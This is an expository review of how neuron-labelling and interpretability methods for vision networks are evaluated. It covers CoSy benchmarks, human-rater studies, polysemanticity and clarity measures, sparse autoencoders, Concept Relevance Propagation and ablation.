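| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.058 |

On the ResNets, Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest AUC on generated pictures, but it was level with LINE for the highest correlation with activations on photographs. A tester who used only the generated pictures would have rejected it despite its results on photographs.

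LINE's high AUC partly reflects its design. It searches for the concept whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and both LINE and this version of the benchmark use Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures. When the researchers switched LINE's generator to FLUX.1, its *CoSy* scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, and its correlations hardly changed.

Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low AUC to cropping, which they think produces misleading image fragments, and they question whether images should be cropped at all when labeling neurons. Dreyer and colleagues, however, suggest that cropping explains SemanticLens's good results on object parts. The evidence for both views is thin. Describe-and-Dissect's correlations are evidence against the idea that cropping fails in general, and Dreyer and colleagues did not test cropping separately when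 they varied SemanticLens's other settings.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried removing the labelled object from photographs with an image-editing model. For a ResNet50 trained to recognise places, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that label to almost zero. This is better evidence than a correlation that the neuron depends on the object, but they give only individual examples, with no success rate. In some cases the editing model left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture, so they could not tell whether the label or the edit was at fault.

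### A comparison with human raters

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues used paid raters to compare five methods on photographs. One of the five was Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng had published the year before. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat". If $c_j(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $j$, and $w_j$ is that concept's weight, the predicted activation is

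$$s(x)=\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)$$

For this example, the prediction is 2.7 for a clear picture of a dog, 1.5 for a cat, 4.2 for a picture of both, and 0 for a car. The method learns the weights either from a dataset's class labels or from SigLIP's estimates. Unlike the other four methods, it fits its predictions to the whole range of activations instead of only the highest.

For the comparison with human raters, the researchers limited every method to simple labels and used the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations with a single concept. A positive weight on a single concept does not change a correlation, so the method's only advantage was its choice of concept.

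The raters judged labels for 100 random neurons in the last stage of a ResNet50 and 100 in the last block of a vision transformer. With five methods, this made 1,000 pairs of neuron and label. The researchers could afford 90 images per pair. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, about 91% of random samples of that size contain no example of it, so they relied on the weighted sampling described above, choosing each image with a probability of

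$$q(x)\propto\big|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)+\varepsilon\big|$$

Here $\bar a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c(x)$ is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.001, lets any image be chosen. Images that both activate the neuron strongly and seem to show the concept are most likely to be chosen.

Two people rated each image. To allow for the raters' 13% error rate, the researchers used Bayes' rule, which turns the two votes, $R$, into a probability that the concept is present:

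$$P(c=1\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid c=1)\,\pi}{P(R\mid c=1)\,\pi+P(R\mid c=0)\,(1-\pi)}$$

$\pi$ is the probability, before anyone has voted, that the concept is present in an image. Two "yes" votes have a probability of 0.87², or 0.757, if the concept is present, and 0.13², or 0.017, if it is absent. If $\pi$ is fixed at 1% for every image, two "yes" votes raise the probability that the concept is present to only 0.31. If $\pi$ instead comes from SigLIP and is 50% for this image, the same votes raise it to 0.98. Because the choice of $\pi$ matters so much with so few votes, the researchers reported results for both.

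At 72 cents per pair, the study cost $720. The average correlations were:

| Method | ResNet50, fixed $\pi$ | ResNet50, $\pi$ from SigLIP | Transformer, fixed $\pi$ | Transformer, $\pi$ from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

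Linear Explanations came first in all four columns, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider its lead clear. SigLIP also supplied the labels for Linear Explanations, so using SigLIP's estimates for $\pi$ could favour that method. The lead is smaller in the columns that depend least on SigLIP. With $\pi$ fixed, Linear Explanations was ahead of the next method by 0.02 on the ResNet50 and 0.03 on the transformer, and the standard errors of the averages were between 0.01 and 0.02. Three of the five methods, including Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, came from the research group that ran the comparison.

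Even the best correlations are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a linear prediction accounts for, which is about 4% for a correlation of 0.21 and about 6% for 0.24. A correct label can still have a low correlation because it doesn't capture how strongly the neuron responds to different pictures of the same concept, and errors by the raters lower the correlation further. Even so, someone who knew only the label could predict very little of what these neurons do.

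Part of the problem is that each label was a single concept. In an automated comparison, with SigLIP in place of the raters, the correlation for the class-label version of Linear Explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on the ResNet50 when it used an average of 4.4 concepts per label instead of one. Adding concepts does not always help, however. When INVERT used formulas of three concepts, its correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on the ResNet50 but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on the transformer.

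The size of a correlation also depends on how researchers compute it. In this automated comparison, CLIP-Dissect's labels for the ResNet50 had a correlation of 0.19, but Zaigrajew and colleagues reported 0.033 for the same method on a ResNet50 trained on the same dataset. Both groups used SigLIP but probably converted its output into predictions differently, so a tester can compare methods within either study but not across the two.

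MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models and can write detailed labels, but they did no better overall than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because they rely mainly on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA initially returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet50 neurons and 20 of the 100 transformer neurons.

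Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA are also slow. On one graphics processor, labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet50 layer would take about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, an hour with Linear Explanations, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA. MAIA's language model also cost about $65 for the 100 ResNet50 neurons. In this study, the two slower methods' labels were no more accurate than those from the faster methods.

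The study covered only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that methods that rely on Broden might do better in early layers or on scene classifiers. Their raters were not experts, which favours everyday labels over technical ones. The researchers recommend raters with the relevant training for medical-imaging networks.

### Neurons in vision-language models

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for a much larger kind of network. It examines LLaVA 1.5, an open model that takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text. The model has 352,256 neurons of the type studied. Some respond mainly to the image, some mainly to the text and some to both, and the researchers tested 800 clear examples of each group.

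The language model GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence explanation of each neuron based on five of the samples that activated the neuron most, with the active regions and words marked. The researchers then used the explanation to predict the activation at each position in five other samples from the neuron's top 20. For images, a segmentation model called Grounded SAM 2 outlined whatever matched the explanation, and the prediction was 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. For text, GPT-4o predicted a value for each word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with explanations based on five random samples.

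| Neurons that respond to | Explanation from top samples | Explanation from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

For image neurons, the score was almost the same whether GPT-4o had seen the samples that activated the neuron most (0.160) or five random ones (0.140). The random samples still came with their activations marked, so 0.140 is not the score of a random explanation. The study did not test random explanations, for instance by swapping explanations between neurons, so it's unclear how much of the 0.160 comes from the explanation. Grounded SAM 2 tends to outline objects, and any prediction that favours prominent objects over background might score fairly well.

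All the test samples were also among the 20 that activated the neuron most. The scores therefore measure how well an explanation predicts where the neuron is active in such an image, but not how well it predicts which images activate the neuron. Xu and colleagues conclude from examples that the explanations are accurate and match human understanding, but their average scores don't support so strong a conclusion.

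### Changing the words, the images or the foundation model

The same network can get different labels when the labelling method's vocabulary changes. *CoSy* added the names of ImageNet's classes to CLIP-Dissect's word list when testing ImageNet models. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect and INVERT with their default vocabularies, without such additions. For a ResNet50, they got AUCs of 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 in *CoSy*. The two studies tested different neurons, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference, but Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the additions had boosted performance.

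Methods that write their own labels also depend on the concepts they start with. In one test, LINE failed to label a neuron "graduation attire", and the researchers suspect this was because none of the ImageNet classes on its starting list was related to that concept.

Labels also depend on the images used. When Yan and colleagues drew a new sample of images from the same dataset, CLIP-Dissect often changed a neuron's label. Switching to a different dataset could have a larger effect, but the benchmark by Dreyer and colleagues paired each vocabulary with its own images, so it cannot isolate that effect.

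SemanticLens's score depends more on the choice of foundation model than CLIP-Dissect's does. Averaged over the five networks and three vocabularies, SemanticLens scored 0.542 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.518 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.491 with a version of CLIP trained on the LAION collection. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.576 and 0.586 with the same three models. SemanticLens was also more sensitive to wording. With Mobile-CLIP, it scored 0.497 when the researchers embedded the bare label and 0.542 when they placed the label in phrases such as "an image of a close up of". CLIP-Dissect's score did not change.

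SemanticLens may be more sensitive because it weights all of a neuron's images equally, whereas CLIP-Dissect gives less weight to images less likely to show the neuron's concept. On two VGG networks, SemanticLens generally did worse with more images per neuron, at least when it selected them by highest local activation instead of average activation. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that VGG neurons have less consistent meanings, so each additional image blurs the average across images. They propose weighting the images in future versions.

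People with an interest in the result can manipulate the labels. The accuracy figures don't cover that case, because all these studies used networks that nobody had altered to mislead a tester.

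## Neurons with several meanings or none that can be named

The labelling methods may not be the only cause of the low correlations between labels and activations. If a neuron has no single meaning, any label that names one concept will describe it badly. The first premise of the argument for component-level testing is that neurons have nameable meanings, which is true of only some neurons.

### Polysemanticity and its look-alikes

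Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers often explain them with the superposition hypothesis. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the hypothesis is that networks encode more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions of activation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. Dogs activate only the first neuron, cars activate only the second, and harps activate both. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first responds to dogs and harps and the second responds to cars and harps. The next layer can still distinguish all three concepts by using both activations. It confuses them only when a dog and a car appear in the same picture, because together they produce the same activations as a harp. If such pictures are rare, the two neurons can represent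 the third concept with few errors.

A tester can observe polysemanticity in a neuron, and superposition is a proposed cause of it. Even a network with plenty of neurons might have a polysemantic one if nothing in training penalised mixing two concepts.

A neuron for an abstract concept can look polysemantic without being so. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons in VGG-16 for abstract properties such as a grey or silver texture. The crops for such a neuron may show very different objects, and an observer who looks only at the objects will miss what they share. The "bullring" neuron that turned out to detect sports grounds in general is a similar case.

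Redundancy means that several neurons respond to the same concept, and each may be easy to name. A concept can instead be spread over many neurons, like the harp in the example or perhaps the Angus cattle that SemanticLens failed to find.

### When the average fits neither meaning

SemanticLens represents a neuron by the average embedding of its crops, which can produce a label that is wrong for every crop. In an invented example, half of a neuron's crops show dogs, which the foundation model embeds at (1, 0, 0), and half show cars, which it embeds at (0, 1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The tester's list contains "dog" and "car", which have the same embeddings as the matching crops, and "horse-drawn carriage" at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), which is closer to the average than either of them.

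| Label | Similarity to dog crops | Similarity to car crops | Similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| horse-drawn carriage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The software labels the neuron "horse-drawn carriage", although no crop shows one and a picture of one might not activate the neuron at all. This label is only the second-best match for each crop, but the software ranks labels by their mean similarity to all the crops. "Horse-drawn carriage" averages 0.60, while "dog" averages 0.50 because it matches only half of the crops, though perfectly. Subtracting the empty-prompt similarity would not change the ranking.

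Anyone who looked at the crops would notice the mistake at once, but doing this for thousands of neurons would be tedious. Dreyer and colleagues therefore propose scores that software can compute from the same embeddings to find neurons whose labels need checking.

### Clarity, redundancy and polysemanticity as numbers

**Clarity** is the average similarity between pairs of a neuron's crops. For crops with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$, it is

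$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}s(v_i,v_j)$$

The software gets the same number without comparing every pair. With a hat for a vector scaled to length 1,

$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat v_i\right\|^2-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This works because the squared length of the average includes the similarity of every crop with every other. It also includes each crop's similarity with itself, which is always 1, and the term $1/n$ removes these self-similarities. If all the crops' embeddings point in the same direction, clarity is 1. For the dog-and-car neuron with 15 crops of each kind, it is 0.48.

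**Redundancy** describes a set of neurons, such as a layer. For each neuron, the software finds the most similar other neuron in the set, then averages these similarities over all $m$ neurons:

$$I_{\text{red}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\, s(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j)$$

If two dog neurons have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to a harp neuron, the redundancy of the three is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3, or 0.67. Two neurons that look redundant by this measure may still have different functions, as with zebra and boarfish stripes.

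**Polysemanticity** starts with a standard clustering algorithm, which divides a neuron's crops into $h$ groups. The software adds up the embeddings in each group to get one vector per group, $u_1,\dots,u_h$, and subtracts the clarity of these vectors from 1:

$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-I_{\text{clarity}}(\{u_1,\dots,u_h\})$$

Dreyer and colleagues used two groups throughout. The double sum in the clarity formula then has only two terms, $s(u_1,u_2)$ and $s(u_2,u_1)$, which are equal, and the factor in front of it is 1/2. The measure reduces to

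$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-s(u_1,u_2)$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two groups. The dog-and-car neuron scores 1.

A neuron with a single meaning will not score 0, because the algorithm splits its crops too. The algorithm might separate dogs' heads from whole dogs, and if those groups had a similarity of 0.8, the neuron would score 0.2. A tester therefore has to choose the score above which a neuron counts as polysemantic.

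A neuron with no theme can score lower than one with two clear themes. For example, a neuron's 20 crops might all show different things, with a similarity of 0.1 between any two. If the algorithm splits them into two groups of ten, the sums of the groups' embeddings have a similarity of 10/19, or 0.53, so the neuron scores only 0.47. The sum of ten unrelated embeddings resembles the overall average, so the two sums resemble each other. The neuron's clarity would be only 0.1, which would show that it has no theme, so the two measures are best used together.

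Neither measure can distinguish a polysemantic neuron from one that represents an abstract concept. Dreyer and colleagues expect low clarity when a concept is so abstract that its examples look unrelated at first.

### Do people agree with the measures?

Dreyer and colleagues checked similarity, clarity and polysemanticity against human judgment in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with tasks of about 15 minutes. They report recruiting over 218 participants, but that figure seems to refer to sets of results, since they collected 306 sets and kept 218 after filtering.

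In the similarity study, participants saw three sets of ten crops, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right in 85.6% of cases. Software that compared the sets' average embeddings and took the most similar pair as the matching one was right in over 97%.

In the clarity study, participants chose the clearer of two sets and rated how easy it was to find a common theme. In the polysemanticity study, they looked at a neuron's 20 strongest crops and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The computed measures correlated with these judgments at above 0.74. The polysemanticity formula matched people's answers better than either clarity or an earlier measure based on how much clarity rises after clustering.

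The filtering makes the results harder to interpret. For the similarity study, the researchers removed participants who found fewer than 55% of the odd sets or whose confidence did not fall when the sets looked more alike. Only 59 of 108 results remained. The 85.6% probably describes these more careful participants, and selecting people whose answers follow the expected pattern may have raised the correlations. Dreyer and colleagues point out that workers on the platform tend to hurry, so the comparison does not establish that software measures similarity better than people can.

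All the neurons in these studies came from the second-to-last layers of ResNets. The studies support using the measures on similar networks, but the researchers also used the measures to compare ResNets with vision transformers.

### Beyond the strongest images

These studies gave people and software the same kind of evidence, a few crops that activate the neuron most strongly. A neuron whose 30 strongest images out of 50,000 (the top 0.06%) all show dogs has high clarity even if cars activate it moderately.

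In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how much such images help people predict a neuron's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. In the easiest version, the new images were also among the most and least activating in ImageNet, and people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

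The researchers repeated the test on two of their networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, using less extreme images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. It fell almost to chance when the explanations were synthetic pictures optimised to activate the neuron. Some neurons that people had understood well in the easy test became hard to predict.

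The researchers looked for a separate peak of very high activations but found that activations tapered off smoothly. This weakens the objection that the 99th percentile belongs to a different type of image, which the examples could not be expected to explain. But a smooth distribution can still contain different concepts at different activation levels, which is why La Rosa and colleagues search for a separate formula in each range of activations.

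Clarity and polysemanticity are best read as descriptions of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. A low clarity score is a good reason to distrust a neuron's label, but a high score gives little information about how the neuron behaves at ordinary activation levels.

### What architecture and training change

Dreyer and colleagues computed the measures for the last layers of many ImageNet classifiers. ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers. The researchers attribute this to the ReLU in ResNets, which ties a high activation to one particular pattern. Transformers often lack a ReLU there, so they can superimpose concepts more easily. Among the ResNets, the small ResNet18 was more polysemantic, perhaps because it has too few neurons for its concepts, while the large ResNet101 was more redundant.

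SemanticLens crops images differently for the two kinds of network, so part of the difference in clarity might come from the cropping. If the token maps it uses for transformers mark the wrong region, the crops will contain more background and look less alike.

Training also matters. The researchers trained four networks on a small subset of ImageNet with an additional penalty on activations in the second-to-last layer:

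$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k^{+}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|Z_i|$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $Z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $k$ is the number of neurons and $k^{+}$ is the number with a nonzero activation. The penalty pushes activations towards zero, so training favours using few neurons per image. The table gives the scores, in per cent, without the penalty and with it at $\lambda=80$.

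| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose in all four networks, but polysemanticity hardly changed in two of them and redundancy rose slightly in one. The researchers left out neurons that never contributed more than 0.5% to a decision. If the penalty silenced many neurons, each remaining neuron had fewer others it could closely match, which would lower redundancy by itself. The results also don't include test accuracies, so it is unclear whether making the neurons clearer reduced accuracy.

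Other settings had less consistent effects. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised VGG-13's clarity from 41.8% to 47.1% but barely changed that of the ResNets. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer than the original ResNet50, had clearer neurons, but longer training reduced clarity in the researchers' experiments on the subset.

Making networks larger does not seem to be enough to make their neurons easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues used their test on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old.

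*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in this test. The researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which should tell participants almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out one answer.

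Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. The transformer's score is 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's is 23 points above its own. This reversed order is a reason for caution about the ResNets' advantage in SemanticLens's scores, although it covers only one pair of networks and the two studies sampled neurons from different layers. Nobody has published corrected baselines for the other seven networks, so the finding about scale rests on raw scores that may not be fully comparable.

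### How many neurons get a trustworthy label

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons in every block of four vision transformers. All four had the same architecture, with 12 blocks of 768 neurons, but were trained differently. One was trained with class labels, one was CLIP's image network, and the other two, DINOv2 and MAE, were trained on images alone. The labels came from the 20,000 common English words used in the original CLIP-Dissect experiments.

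The researchers kept a neuron's label only if its similarity score was high enough. On average, 309 to 331 neurons per block (40% to 43%) kept their labels, as did 893 of the 2,048 neurons (44%) in the last layer of a ResNet50.

These shares mostly reflect the cutoff, rather than how many neurons have a nameable meaning. Dorszewski and colleagues set the cutoff at each layer's mean score so that they could compare similar numbers of neurons across networks. In most distributions, roughly half of the values exceed the mean, whether the labels are good or bad. They acknowledge that this choice hides differences between networks. DINOv2's mean score was about 0.21 and the others' about 0.17, so more of DINOv2's neurons would have passed a common cutoff.

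Human judgments give a more independent estimate. Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study by Oikarinen and Weng in which 55% to 80% of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions fitted and 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple label. Mu and Andreas inspected neurons by hand and found that a similar share responded to unrelated things. Both studies used the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so the share of neurons with one meaning across all their activations is probably lower than these figures suggest.

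The transformer study is more informative about redundancy. Early blocks had fewer than 100 different labels and late blocks about twice as many, although the number of labelled neurons stayed nearly the same. In the first block of the transformer trained on class labels, 19 neurons were labelled "green".

The first premise holds well enough to make an inventory of neurons useful to a tester, but a large minority of entries will be blank or misleading. An entry may be blank because the neuron is polysemantic or abstract, or because of a flaw in the vocabulary or CLIP.

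### Sparse autoencoders as a replacement for neurons

If superposition is the cause of polysemantic neurons, the network's concepts correspond to directions across many neurons, and a tester could look for those directions instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. For a layer's activations $x$, it computes

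$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b$$

The first formula turns $x$ into a list $z$ of new units, called latents, which usually outnumber the neurons. The second approximately reconstructs $x$ from $z$. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most latents at zero for any one image. Some versions do this with a penalty, while "TopK" versions keep only the $K$ highest latents.

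In the example of two neurons and three concepts, an ideal SAE would have one latent each for dogs, cars and harps. Software can collect crops for a latent as it does for a neuron, and Dreyer and colleagues say that SemanticLens also works with SAEs, although they did not test this. An audit of latents would miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe three common faults in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE may split one concept among several latents, so that "striped belly" becomes one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A general latent may fail to respond to cases that a more specialised one covers. Concepts that often occur together may merge into one latent, giving it several meanings, which is the problem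 SAEs were meant to solve.

Much of the favourable evidence on vision models relies on a monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which uses the score as its main measure, describes it as the similarity among the images that most strongly activate a latent. The score is close to SemanticLens's clarity measure but gives more weight to images with higher activations.

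Klotz and colleagues found that this score barely distinguished a trained SAE from one with random weights, and that it changed little when they replaced the latents with random activations. They concede that they averaged the score over all latents, which it was not designed for. Still, a score that is almost as high for random units is weak evidence that training has found real concepts. Clarity may have the same weakness, and comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised copy would be a simple way to check.

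Their own tests use annotated photographs of birds and everyday scenes. In the first, they look for up to three latents that are active on the images with a certain attribute and inactive on the rest. In the second, an image generator changes one attribute, for instance a bird's belly from solid to striped. The latents for the new attribute should switch on and those for the old one should switch off. The score is

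$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ that for the removed one. Switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1, so a perfect result for the birds is 2.

Trained SAEs did clearly better than random ones on both tests, which is good evidence that some latents track concepts people can name. But they did much worse than linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so they isolated only part of the information in the embeddings. Adding latents to the TopK SAEs for the bird pictures improved the match with the annotations up to a point, but the response to edited images deteriorated early. A larger set of latents offers more chances to find one that correlates with an attribute in the dataset without depending on it.

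Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers and showed people images that activate a latent, with the active regions marked. Participants then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on class labels. Four foundation models of the same size scored lower, from 71 for DINOv2 to 79.7 for CLIP.

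In a separate task, participants described latents in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which they had been worst at locating. DINOv2 also had the highest label scores in the study by Dorszewski and colleagues, which examined neurons instead of SAE latents. Examples that look coherent may make people too confident in their descriptions and lead software to score labels too highly.

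Neither Klotz and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues ran the same tests on the original neurons, so their results do not show how much a tester would gain by switching from neurons to latents.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes latents without using images that activate them. The researchers give a blank white image to a model that accepts pictures and answers in text, then artificially activate one latent in its vision encoder. The model's language component then describes the concept as if it were in the picture. This avoids the bias towards images that activate the latent most strongly, but it shows only how the latent affects the model's answer, so a tester would still have to check which real images activate it.

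## Auditing a decision: valid, spurious and unexplained neurons

A correct label describes what activates a neuron, but not whether the network uses that activation. To conclude that watermarks mislead a classifier about oxen, a tester has to show that some neuron detects watermarks, that the network uses this neuron for the class "ox", and that adding a watermark to a picture changes the output. Even if the network uses such a neuron for oxen, the watermark may activate other neurons that lower the "ox" score by the same amount. A watermark can also change the output by slightly changing the activations of many neurons, even if no single neuron detects it.

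### Passing a score backwards

SemanticLens uses Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) both to measure how much the network uses a neuron and to crop images. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built CRP on layer-wise relevance propagation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). That older method starts from the network's score for a class and divides it among the neurons one layer below, in proportion to what each contributed.

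Neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. If $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has already received, then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8. The contributions add up to 4, so the software doubles each one, giving the three neurons relevances of 6, 4 and −2. A negative value means evidence against the class. The shares add up to 8, and the total stays the same as the software repeats the step down to the pixels.

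CRP adds a filter. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one neuron, or a few, and sets the rest to zero before continuing:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\mathbf 1[j\in\theta]\,R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of chosen neurons, and the bracket is 1 for neurons in the set and 0 for others. The result is a map of the pixels through which the chosen neurons affected the score for a class such as "dog". The values in the map add up to the neurons' relevance for that class and image.

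The basic formula becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because $z_j$ is then close to zero. The software therefore uses modified rules, such as adding a small constant to the denominator or counting only positive contributions. Counting only positive contributions in the example would give the neurons 4.8, 3.2 and 0 instead of 6, 4 and −2. Two reasonable rules can therefore give the same neuron different shares of the relevance.

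Relevance is simplest to calculate in the last layer of a network such as ResNet50v2, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations plus a constant. The basic formula gives each neuron a relevance equal to its term in the sum. Switching the neuron off would lower the class's score by that amount.

Even there, a neuron with high relevance does not necessarily decide the answer. In a hypothetical example, a picture scores 12 for "ox" and 11 for "water buffalo". One neuron contributes 5 to each score, which is 42% of the "ox" score, but removing it leaves scores of 7 and 6, so the answer is still "ox". A second neuron contributes 1.5 to "ox", which is 12.5% of that score, and nothing to "water buffalo". Removing it lowers the "ox" score to 10.5, so the answer changes to "water buffalo".

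### Similar activations, different uses

Achtibat and colleagues found a group of neurons in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, four of these neurons activated in partly overlapping areas. CRP showed that the two for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, these effects were almost reversed. The fourth neuron had little relevance in either case but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". A tester who saw only labels and activations might have treated all four as duplicates.

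The same researchers proposed choosing a neuron's example images by relevance instead of activation. This gives a separate set of examples for each class, which shows what the neuron does for that class. They examined six neurons in another VGG-16 that seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images in which these neurons were most relevant showed that the network used them to detect written characters.

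One of the six, neuron 361, helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers from faint watermarks in the images. It also helped with pumas and spiderwebs, where it responded to the whiskers and the web. Deleting the neuron would remove a shortcut for some classes but valid evidence for others, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network separately for each class.

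They also tested whether people could tell from CRP maps and examples if a black border around a picture had influenced a prediction. They had trained one network to rely on the border and another not to. With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. The next-best method, Grad-CAM, reached 74.9% and 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. CRP was clearly the most useful method, but participants still thought the border had mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it hadn't. Each method had only 25 participants, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

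### Switching neurons off

Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a neuron. The tester sets the neuron's activation to zero and runs the rest of the network again. Achtibat and colleagues did this for an ImageNet picture of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They switched off the 20 neurons most relevant in the watermark's area, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in four classes. The neurons had helped the prediction, as their relevance scores indicated, but the network could also recognise the safe by other features. A tester would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the scores that the prediction depended on the watermark.

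Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is. Suppose a neuron in a later layer activates when either of two watermark neurons does. Switching off only one changes nothing because the other is sufficient, so a tester who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would show that the network relies on watermarks. Relevance propagation would usually split the relevance between the two.

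An activation of zero may also be unusual for the network. In a vision transformer, a neuron's activation might normally lie between 2 and 4, so zero would be a strong signal, not a missing one. Some researchers therefore use a reference value instead of zero, such as the neuron's activation on another picture.

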